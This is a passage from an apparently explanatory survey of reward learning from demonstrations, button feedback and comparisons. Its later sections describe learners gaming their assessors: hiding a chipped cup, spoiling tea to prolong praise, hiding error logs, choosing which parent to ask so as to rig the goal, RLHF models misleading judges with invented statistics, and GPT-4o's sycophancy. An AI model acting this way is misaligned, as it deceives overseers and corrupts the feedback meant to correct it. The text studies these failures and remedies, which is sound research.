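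When the same person provides both the demonstrations and the assessments, the two are likely to share errors. An owner who doesn't know that noisy cleaning disturbs the neighbours might both demonstrate it and approve of it. A learner with a better model of its teacher can allow for this correlation, but it can't learn from that model that the noise disturbs the neighbours.

### When the channels conflict

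Disagreement between channels at least shows that something is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily but keep giving in. A robot that is confident in its models of both channels must be wrong about at least one of them.

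Multiplying the likelihoods can then produce a strange answer. Suppose the robot also considers the possibility that Alice really wants pasta:

| What Alice wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 22% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 | 22% |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 57% |

The learner infers that pasta is the most likely answer, though neither channel gives much evidence for it. This happens because each channel's model assigns almost no probability to the answer the other channel favours.

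When two sources of information about what a person wants conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the robot become less certain, keep its options open and ask for more information. In their example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones. She can pay $1 for a 9-hour flight, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. If the robot averaged the weights on time and money implied by her words and by her bookings, it would choose the $2 flight. But each of the four flights is the best choice for some balance between time and money, so the robot should check with her before it books.

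Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts with one reward function from each channel and works like this:

1. The learner picks a random proportion, such as 30%.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories, 30% of them from an agent that pursues the first reward function and the rest from one that pursues the second.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the whole mixture.
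4. It repeats this with other proportions to get a range of reward functions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these reward functions earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the original two. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the agent plans with the same small amount of randomness throughout.

They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. If one channel favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough and then wait, since dough is useful for both. The new method was among the best at keeping one reward function from overwhelming the other, although the robot sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough.

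Pasta needs flour rather than dough, so the robot should leave the flour alone if both channels might be partly wrong and Alice might want pasta after all. Under the original method, the robot makes the dough because neither channel's reward function leads to pasta. The method relies on the behaviour the two channels have in common, so it doesn't protect against an error they share. A variant allows for pasta by taking the weight of each feature from either channel, which gives it more reward functions to consider. This is more cautious, but the robot has to ask more questions before it can cook anything.

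## Can one channel teach the learner how to read the other?

When Alice's words and choices conflict, the robot can ask her another question or look at its own records. If it knows what she wanted on some earlier occasions, it can check whether her words or her choices were the better guide. Cederborg and Oudeyer built their formalism around this idea. They treat demonstrations, button presses, spoken comments, facial expressions and even brain recordings as the same general kind of evidence, which the learner has to learn to interpret.

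In Cederborg and Oudeyer's view, every learning algorithm contains a guess about what some signal means, which they call an interpretation hypothesis. TAMER and COACH, for instance, can receive the same button press and change the robot's behaviour in opposite directions. Designers usually choose one hypothesis and keep it, but Cederborg and Oudeyer's learner keeps several at once. Each hypothesis predicts what the teacher will do next, so the learner can drop or adjust the ones that predict badly.

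### What does the button compare?

In one example, a teacher has a plus button and a minus button, both with a volume control, and knows only that they are for giving feedback. The teacher might use them to compare the robot's latest action with the best possible action, the best action the teacher has seen, or the robot's last two or last seven actions.

Suppose the robot already knows how good its tea is on a scale from 0 to 10, and it serves five cups. Each reading predicts different presses:

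| Cup | Quality | Compared with the best possible | Compared with the best earlier cup | Compared with the average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | +4 | – |
| 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

A plus after the second cup rules out a comparison with the best possible tea. If the presses then fade to zero while the robot keeps serving the same mediocre tea, the owner is comparing each cup with recent ones. With a window of seven cups, the presses would reach zero only on the eighth identical cup, so the robot can also estimate the length of the window. It can repeat a cup on purpose to find out what the button means, but the owner's tea won't improve during the test.

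A wrong reading can seriously mislead the robot. If it thinks the owner compares each cup with perfect tea, it would take the silence after the fifth cup to mean that the tea was perfect.

Silence can have other meanings. Cederborg and Oudeyer's review includes a 2014 model by Robert Loftin and colleagues that describes each teacher with three numbers: how often they misjudge an action, how often they praise one they think is right, and how often they criticise one they think is wrong. A teacher who never misjudges, praises 20% of correct actions and criticises 90% of incorrect ones will say nothing after 80% of correct actions and 10% of incorrect ones. Silence from this teacher is evidence that the action was correct, because it is eight times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. If a teacher praises often and seldom criticises, silence would suggest that the action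 was wrong.

### A simple task as a dictionary

The robot could test those readings only because it knew how good its tea was. It can learn this from demonstrations of a simple task. Once it has learned the task, it works out which reading fits the presses it received while practising. It can then use presses to learn tasks that the owner can't demonstrate, such as carrying five cups at once.

The robot doesn't have to be certain of the task first. Let $R_m$ be a possible goal, $\Omega_n$ a possible reading, and $f$ the signal that follows action $a$ in situation $s$ after history $h$. If the goal and the reading are independent at the start, Cederborg and Oudeyer's learner gives each pair the probability

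$$P(R_m, \Omega_n \mid f) \propto P(R_m)\, P(\Omega_n)\, P(f \mid s, a, h, R_m, \Omega_n)$$

Adding up the pairs that share a goal gives the probability of that goal, and adding up the pairs that share a reading gives the probability of that reading. (The formulas printed in the paper for these totals count a prior twice, which is harmless only when the candidates start out equally likely.)

For example, suppose demonstrations have made the robot 90% sure that the cup belongs on the saucer rather than off it. The owner has a green button and a red one, either of which could mean "good", and presses the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot puts the cup on the saucer and the owner presses green:

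| Goal | Button for "good" | Before the press | After the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the saucer | Green | 45% | 81% |
| On the saucer | Red | 45% | 9% |
| Off the saucer | Green | 5% | 1% |
| Off the saucer | Red | 5% | 9% |

The robot is now 82% sure that green means "good", but still only 90% sure about the saucer. More green presses for the same action would raise the 82% towards 90% but not above it, because the robot's interpretation of the button depends on its belief about the saucer.

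A second task removes this limit. Suppose the robot is also 90% sure, from separate demonstrations, that the owner wants milk, and the owner reliably presses green for milk as well. Either green means "good" and the robot learned both goals correctly, or red means "good" and it got both wrong. The odds are 81 to 1 in favour of green, so the button presses have made the robot almost 99% sure of both what green means and what the owner wants in each task. This assumes that a mistake in one set of demonstrations doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

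According to Cederborg and Oudeyer, the robot can start from one very weak assumption, either that demonstrated actions are more likely to be good than random ones or that high scores tend to follow good actions. If the assumption it starts with is correct, the robot can discover the other.

Real teachers also use one button for several purposes. An owner might press plus because the tea is good, because it is better than last time, or to encourage a robot that has failed repeatedly and looks sad. Cederborg and Oudeyer model these as separate habits, each with its own triggers. They propose an algorithm that alternates among estimating which habit produced each signal, how each habit works and what the teacher wants. Statisticians use the same approach to sort points into clusters when they know neither the clusters nor which points belong to them. If the robot infers that a press was encouragement,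 it can ignore the press instead of learning that failure is good.

### Grimaces after failed demonstrations

The robot can also use a known task to learn how to recognise failed demonstrations. Cederborg and Oudeyer consider a teacher who often fails at the task they are demonstrating. If the task is simple and the robot sees many attempts, it can still work out the goal and then identify the failed attempts. It can look for a facial expression or tone of voice that usually accompanied those failures, and watch for the same sign during harder tasks.

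Suppose the robot finds that the owner grimaces after 70% of failed demonstrations and 10% of successful ones. In a harder task, the owner fails half the time. If the robot discards every demonstration that ends in a grimace, the failure rate among the rest falls from 50% to 25%. Grimaces are therefore useful for filtering demonstrations, even though the robot loses 10% of the successful ones and keeps 30% of the failures.

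The learner can use the same method to learn when assessments are unreliable. In another of their examples, a teacher's assessments are wrong 10% of the time because an object is out of sight. The learner can still learn the task, then identify the wrong assessments and notice that something was blocking the teacher's view each time. In later tasks, it can give less weight to assessments made when the teacher's view is blocked.

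The learner still has to test what each new sign means. Cederborg warns in his later survey that smiles and frowns may not work like plus and minus buttons, so a robot that maximises smiles could repeat the mistake of robots that maximise praise. A teacher might grimace at hot steam as well as at a failed pour.

Cederborg and Oudeyer's paper is theoretical, with no experiments. It starts with a teacher who has a fixed utility function and sends signals in a known way, then removes the simplifying assumptions in stages until the learner faces a real person with informed preferences. Exact calculation is infeasible at that stage, and the paper only outlines approximate methods. Cederborg and Oudeyer also acknowledge that some combinations of a goal and a way of reading the signals predict identical signals. The learner can then only weigh those combinations by their prior probabilities, which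 is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

### Robots that start with no known signals

Researchers have built simpler versions of this learner. Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) presented one that received comments such as "good robot" and "go left". It started with the meanings of some comments and worked out the rest while learning the task. *Robot learning simultaneously a task and how to interpret human instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013) removed the need for any signals with known meanings and allowed signals that aren't separate symbols.

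The robot can manage this because a wrong goal tends to make the teacher seem inconsistent. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), illustrate this with a small T-shaped world of seven squares. The teacher wants the robot at the left end of the crossbar, but the robot knows only that the goal is one of the two ends. After each move it receives a signal. Call the two kinds of signal X and Y:

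| Move | Signal | Label if the goal is on the left | Label if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the crossbar | X | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the crossbar | Y | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the stem | X | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | Y | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the robot only moves along the crossbar, X after a move left could mean "correct" with the goal on the left or "incorrect" with the goal on the right, and more moves along the crossbar can't settle which. Moves on the stem show that X means "correct", because going up is correct for either goal, but they can't show which goal it is. The robot needs both kinds of move to identify the goal. If it gets X for moving left and for moving up, the goal must be on the left, because a goal on the right would require X to mean "incorrect" for the first move and "correct" for the second.

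Like the demonstrated task in the saucer example, the stem therefore gives the robot some actions whose correctness it already knows. Without a stem, a robot that could only move left or right would never resolve the ambiguity. It could do so if it were also able to stand still in the middle of the crossbar, because that is wrong for both goals.

Real signals are noisier than X and Y, so the learner uses a statistical version of this check:

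1. For each possible task, it labels every past signal as "correct" or "incorrect", according to whether the robot's action was right for that task.
2. It trains a classifier to predict these labels from the signals, and tests it on signals left out of the training.
3. It prefers the task whose labels the classifier predicts best.
4. Once one task is far enough ahead of every other, it carries out that task and keeps the labels to help it learn the next one.

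Grizou and colleagues designed the method for brain recordings, which differ depending on whether a person judges a machine's action to be right or wrong. Earlier systems could distinguish the two with about 80% accuracy, but only after 30 to 40 minutes of calibration for each user. In the new test, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the goal. Even an agent that interpreted every signal correctly would need at least five yes-or-no answers to be sure of the goal.

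In tests with artificial signals and real brain recordings, the agent could start on the task without calibration. To work efficiently, it had to choose moves that reduced its uncertainty about both the goal and what the signals meant. The result shows that a machine can learn the meaning of a signal without separate training, at least in a small world where it can list every possible task.

Such a list is a strong requirement. *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, Grizou's thesis on this work, assumes that the robot has a limited set of possible tasks that includes the true one. If the true task is missing, the robot may settle on whichever wrong task makes the signals look most consistent. The method also assumes that each signal keeps its meaning. If the teacher judges the robot against its recent behaviour, as the trainers of virtual dogs seemed to do, the robot could mistake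 a change in the signals for evidence about the goal.

### Experts who are reliable, useless or inverted

A robot with several teachers can compare them with one another. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study a learner that receives comparisons from several experts. Some experts usually prefer the better attempt, some answer at random, and some consistently prefer the worse one. The learner gives each expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and assumes that

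$$P_k(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k \left[G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)\right]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality coefficient that can be negative. If the trust is positive, the learner accepts the expert's preferences. If it is near zero, the learner mostly ignores them, and if it is negative, the learner reverses them. An expert who is always wrong is therefore as informative as one who is always right.

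The data depend only on the product of the trust and the difference in return. Suppose strong tea is worth 2 more than weak tea, Ann has a trust of 1 and Ben has a trust of −1. Ann then chooses strong tea 88% of the time and Ben 12%. If weak tea is worth 2 more and the trust values are swapped, the model predicts the same choices. A learner that picks the wrong explanation will serve the tea its owner likes less, and more comparisons from Ann and Ben won't correct it.

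Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only harmful ambiguity left, provided that the comparisons link all the attempts and that the experts are linked by shared comparisons of attempts with different returns. Any two solutions that fit the same probabilities are then related by

$$G'(\xi) = a\,G(\xi) + b \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha'_k = \alpha_k / a$$

for some $a$ other than zero. The constant $b$ affects no comparison between attempts. Fixing the largest trust value at 1 or −1 determines the size of $a$, which leaves only its sign.

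The learner settles the sign by majority. At the start of training, it trusts every expert equally and gives every attempt the same reward. Its first update therefore works like an ordinary vote, and the larger side sets the direction. Experts who agree with this direction gain trust, and the trust of those who oppose it eventually becomes negative. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with starting from large random rewards, and counted how often the learned rewards pointed the right way in 200 simulated runs:

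| Experts | Random start | Equal start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 useless | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 62.5% | 0% |

A further test covered every mixture of ten reliable, inverted and useless experts. With an equal start, the learner found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered inverted ones, and failed when there were more inverted experts. Useless experts mattered little unless the numbers of reliable and inverted experts were nearly equal.

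The method also improved behaviour in simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts was inverted. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, the best rival succeeded roughly half as often, and a standard method that treats all experts as equally reliable stayed near zero. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three useless experts with an inverted one raised the average score from 263 to 533, because the learner could reverse the inverted expert's answers.

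All the experts were simulated, and most kept the same tendency throughout. In one test, the learner mostly ignored an expert that inverted its answers only some of the time. The experts in the robot tasks judged separate sets of attempts, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Only the shared reward model connected their comparisons.

Settling the sign by majority is risky. Suppose three people in a house want milk in their tea and the fourth wants lemon. The learner may give the fourth person negative trust and treat their requests for lemon as evidence for milk. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the method where people legitimately disagree, because it assumes that everyone judges by the same goal.

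They suggest that future work could determine the sign with evidence from outside the comparisons. A demonstration would be a natural choice. The two solutions rank all attempts in opposite orders, so a learner can tell which order is right if it knows only that the demonstration is better than most random behaviour. This would work even without a majority of reliable experts, as long as the learner is right about the demonstration.

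### Feedback about the learning itself

In each of these systems, the designer still sets something that the teacher can't correct, such as the list of possible tasks or the rule for adjusting trust. Abram Demski argues for making those parts correctable too in *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Demski's main example is language. People learn to speak without a complete list of rules, and the rules they can state don't fit everything they say. Other speakers correct them only occasionally, and sometimes wrongly. They still learn to speak well, so it must be possible to learn a standard that nobody can state perfectly. Demski wants a learner to meet three requirements:

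- It treats no feedback as certainly correct, and may come to distrust a whole type of feedback.
- It can revise what it thinks any feedback means, including feedback it received long ago.
- It accepts feedback on how it thinks and learns, as well as on what it does.

Suppose the robot stops serving lemon tea because the owner once pressed "bad" at six in the morning. The owner could correct that one conclusion by pressing "good" for the next lemon tea. Or the owner could say, "Don't conclude anything from what I press before breakfast," which changes how the robot learns and could prevent many other mistakes.

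This kind of feedback is useful when a robot does the right thing for a bad reason. If the robot keeps a child away from boiling water only because its owner is watching, the owner will find nothing to criticise in its actions. The owner would need some way to inspect the robot's reasoning in order to criticise it.

### Does sharing feedback stop the regress?

One objection is that the robot also has to interpret the remark about breakfast. It needs a rule for understanding comments about its learning, then a rule for revising that rule, and so on, but the owner can't give feedback at infinitely many levels.

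Demski proposes sharing feedback between levels, so that the robot can learn something at every level from a single remark. For example, it could take the remark about breakfast as a reason to discount early presses, early comments about presses and any early advice on how to interpret comments. Demski rejects the simpler solution of a separate supervising program, because nobody could correct the supervisor in the same way.

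Sharing lessons between the channels reduces the feedback the owner has to give, but the robot still has to assume which lessons carry over, and it may be wrong. For example, the owner may press buttons carelessly before breakfast but choose their words with care. If the robot assumes the owner is careless with both, it will ignore good advice.

A review of the agenda on the same forum, written by Jérémy with the approval of Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, examines three ways to stop the regress and finds none of them satisfactory:

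| Proposal | Objection in the review |
|---|---|
| Learn what people really mean by their feedback | This restates the problem, because the learner needs trustworthy feedback to learn it |
| Let one learner handle all levels, using a principle such as Occam's razor | Nothing provides feedback on how the learner applies the principle |
| Have one level that accepts feedback about itself | The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and different learners may reach different conclusions |

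The proposal for a single learner also works only if all the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information. Suppose mistakes at the first level can affect half of the robot's choices, those at the second a quarter, those at the third an eighth, and so on. The levels above the third then affect at most an eighth of its choices together, so the designer could reasonably stop there. But the higher levels may matter more, because a mistake in how the robot revises its readings could spoil every reading.

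Letting a level judge itself also creates a technical problem. A hypothesis about how to learn may imply something about its own credibility, so the robot's confidence in it would depend partly on that same confidence. Standard Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case. Demski checked a design called recursive quantilizers against the requirements and concluded that it fell short on revising the meaning of feedback, and perhaps on accepting feedback about the learning process.

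Jérémy accepts that a research agenda may leave such problems open, but objects that the language example suggests a single standard of correct use, when journalism and fiction, for instance, have different standards for facts. Jérémy also objects that the agenda doesn't define "feedback" or "process" and doesn't show that its requirements are necessary for safety, although Demski argued for their importance in a later post.

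The case for unlimited levels is weak in practice. People find it hard to judge abstract rules for learning, and they may overlook problems that would be obvious in a concrete case. A robot that can revise how it interprets the buttons, and remains uncertain about the result, may already behave well enough to make tea. It would still depend on a fixed rule for making those revisions, so its designer would need some way to change that rule if it turned out to be wrong.

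## What if the learner influences the assessments it receives?

A robot that reads the buttons correctly can still influence which one its owner presses, because it chooses the behaviour the owner assesses and often controls how much of it the owner sees. Demonstrations usually avoid this problem because the owner makes the tea before the robot has done anything.

### Hiding a chipped cup

Suppose the robot chips a cup while washing up. The owner presses "bad" if the chip is in view, but "good" if the robot has turned the chip to the wall, because the shelf then looks tidy. A robot that maximises approval will therefore hide the chip. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that revealing a possible mistake can lower the score a learner expects while making the score more accurate. A robot that treats assessments as evidence should leave the chip in view, because the owner's reaction shows how much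 chips matter.

The learner that deliberately learns slowly to keep receiving praise exploits its teacher in a similar way. Suppose the owner gives +1 for a good cup of tea and −1 for a bad one, and stops after three good cups in a row. A robot that makes every cup well collects a total of 3. A robot that spoils every third cup collects a net 1 from every three cups until the owner loses patience, so if the owner continues for ten cups, it collects 4. Cederborg adds that a learner could secretly make a mess to earn praise for cleaning it up. If the teacher criticises more than they praise, the learner could make teaching so unpleasant that the teacher gives up.

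A learner gains from manipulating its assessments only if it wants approval for its own sake. But a learner that treats approval as evidence of what its teacher wants can still draw the wrong conclusion if it doesn't know what the teacher saw.

### Teachers who see only part of the behaviour

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a learner that assumes its teacher sees everything, when the teacher actually sees only part of each attempt and guesses the rest. Let $G(\xi)$ be the true return of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)$ the return that the teacher would estimate from what they see. With unlimited comparisons, the learner ends up maximising $G_{\text{obs}}$. The teacher can be wrong in two directions:

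$$E^+(\xi) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) - G(\xi)) \quad \text{and} \quad E^-(\xi) = \max(0,\, G(\xi) - G_{\text{obs}}(\xi))$$

For a policy $\pi$, let $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ be the averages of these errors, and let $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ be the averages of the true and estimated returns. Lang and colleagues compare the learned policy $\pi$ with the truly best policy $\pi^*$ and define two failures:

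- Deceptive inflation: the learned policy looks better to the teacher and makes them overestimate more, so $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$ and $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)$.
- Overjustification: the learned policy makes the teacher underestimate less but is actually worse, so $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$.

In their main example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. Installing a driver is worth 1. The agent can then try to install a second program, which is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also hide error messages. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −6. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the agent left it alone or hid a failure. In the table, the second installation works half the time. When the program is missing from the log, the trusting user thinks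 there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and the suspicious user thinks the chance is 90%.

| What the agent does | True return | Trusting user's estimate | Suspicious user's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the second program alone | 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

An agent trained on the trusting user's comparisons learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation, while one trained on the suspicious user's comparisons learns to show them. Suppose the installation works only 30% of the time. Attempting it with errors visible is then worth 0.5, so the agent should leave the program alone, which is worth 1. The suspicious user still values a silent log at −4.4, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway. This is called overjustification, because the agent accepts a lower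 expected value to show that it is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the learned policy isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy doesn't look optimal to the teacher. They assume that the same events always look the same to the teacher. Their proof mainly uses the identity $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$, which holds for any policy. The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal policy, so it must have a higher $\bar{E}^+$ or a lower $\bar{E}^-$.

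### Choosing which parent to ask

Worse, a learner that acts while it is still learning can choose its actions for their effect on what it will learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child would earn a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the right goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is.

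If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. An agent like this will accept a loss under every goal it is considering in order to end up with the easiest one.

The learner may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid with both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. As long as it hadn't asked, it could count the money as worth half of 10, so it took the money and valued the result at 4.9. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

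They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible world. The agent's actions can affect how soon it finds out which world it is in, but not which goal belongs to that world. For example, if the parents always agree, the agent learns the same fact whichever one it asks.

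A weaker condition, which they call unriggability, requires only that the agent can't change its expected reward function. This still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one that should win, so the expected reward function is unchanged, but the agent now only has to lose the game to get the reward.

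Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the agent would have learned under some fixed policy. For the child, this could be whatever the mother would say if asked. In the grid, an agent that followed this rule and already knew her answer went straight to the right reward. However, the designer has to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This complicates Demski's proposal that people should be able to correct every level of a learner, because the learner could try to influence each correction.

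### Wrong answers that look right

The agents in these examples are tiny, and their designers chose the rewards to make the problem visible. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Both first learned from demonstrations and then practised with a reward that stood in for human approval. The programming model earned its reward when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests.

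Wen and colleagues then asked 35 people to judge answers within three minutes each, with the passage in front of them, and ten students to judge programs within ten minutes. The models' answers were hardly more accurate after practice, but people approved of them more often. The last two columns show how often people approved of wrong answers:

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Before practice | After practice |
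|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed all the tests the judges wrote. Models trained with the true measure of correctness misled people much less, so the reward seems to be at fault.

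This failure differs from the one in Atari games, where agents exploited a frozen reward model and an annotator who saw that behaviour could mark it down. Here the behaviour fools the assessor too, so fresh assessments don't help.

However, the experiment had serious flaws, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The training program had also cut the passages so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When they gave both models the full text and used a newer language model, practice raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. A version of this critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language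 models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and used no human judges, so they haven't shown that people would no longer be misled. The original judges had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after training. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that practising against an ill-informed assessor can produce answers that fool a better-informed one, but weak evidence that ordinary training does this.

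### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI saw a related problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

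The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

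User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update, because a test based on approval will miss a fault that people approve of. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI relied on the users' opinion.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Recent studies suggest that user approval is still a poor guide to accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed politics or wrote emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful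 and less satisfying than the others, and they rated the ordinary and flattering versions about the same. They gave these ratings without seeing the accuracy results, which a learner trained on the ratings would also lack.

Comparisons of two answers seem to favour flattery less strongly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it ranged from +23.4 in one collection to −2.3 in another. The results can therefore depend a great deal on whom researchers ask and how they ask them.

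It is also unclear how much of a model's flattery comes from assessments. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three kinds of flattery in three families of open models after each stage of training. After learning from demonstrations, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models, which found that alignment training increased flattery.

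Their result doesn't rule out assessments as a cause, because other language models had written many of the demonstrations. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so they may have passed on a habit they learned from people's approval.

### What demonstrations can anchor

The robot can't control the first cups of tea that the owner makes. Armstrong and colleagues compare a goal that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago with one that somebody will write in an hour. The agent can only read the first goal, but it can tamper with the second. Finished demonstrations are like the first goal, as long as the robot can't change how it interprets them.

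Demonstrations can still lose their influence if the robot trusts later assessments too much. Suppose the owner's demonstrations include throwing away chipped cups, and the robot gives odds of 100 to 1 that chips matter. On three occasions, it then turns a cup so that the chip faces the wall, and the owner says "good" each time. If the robot assumes that the owner saw the chip and is wrong 10% of the time, each "good" shifts the odds by a factor of 9. The three together shift them by a factor of 729, to about 7 to 1 that chips don't matter. If the robot takes into account that the owner couldn't see the chip, the assessments give no evidence about chips and the odds stay at 100 to 1.

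In language models, the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model is a cruder way to keep behaviour close to the demonstrations, because it applies whether or not the assessor was well informed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more specific limit that stops preference training from making the model agree with users more than it did before. If the model has already learned to flatter from the demonstrations, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, this limit would not remove the flattery.

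The learner can also influence later demonstrations. In DAgger, the robot's mistakes determine which situations the expert must handle. A robot biased towards an easy goal could steer into situations where the expert's answers would support that goal.

Even demonstrations that the learner hasn't influenced provide little information about strategies that no teacher has tried. Suppose the robot discovers that it can serve tea in ten seconds by keeping the kettle simmering all day. The owner has never done this, perhaps because of the cost and the risk of fire, or perhaps because it never occurred to them. The demonstrations fit both explanations. Asking the owner to assess the new method doesn't reveal which is correct, because the owner sees the quick tea but not the simmering kettle. Cederborg and Oudeyer warn that a creative strategy may have effects that the teacher doesn't see, can't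 predict or has never considered. Assessments are therefore least reliable for new strategies, which is also where the learner needs them most.

### Better-informed assessors and cautious learners

The most direct remedy is to show the assessor more. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, the models answered 72% of the questions correctly when given the full text and learned almost nothing without it. Full information is often hard to provide, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few assessments by people who see everything with many by people who don't. They also suggest letting the assessor question the learner about what happened, but the assessor then needs a way to tell whether the answers are true.

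Teachers can also see more of what the learner does by assessing each step as well as the result. A user who checks every command would notice the one that hides errors, and an owner who looks in on the kitchen would notice the kettle. This takes much more of the teacher's time. The learner may also go back to circling to collect praise for intermediate steps, unless it treats the assessments as information instead of adding them up. A learner can also make a step look good, as happened with the hard-to-read programs.

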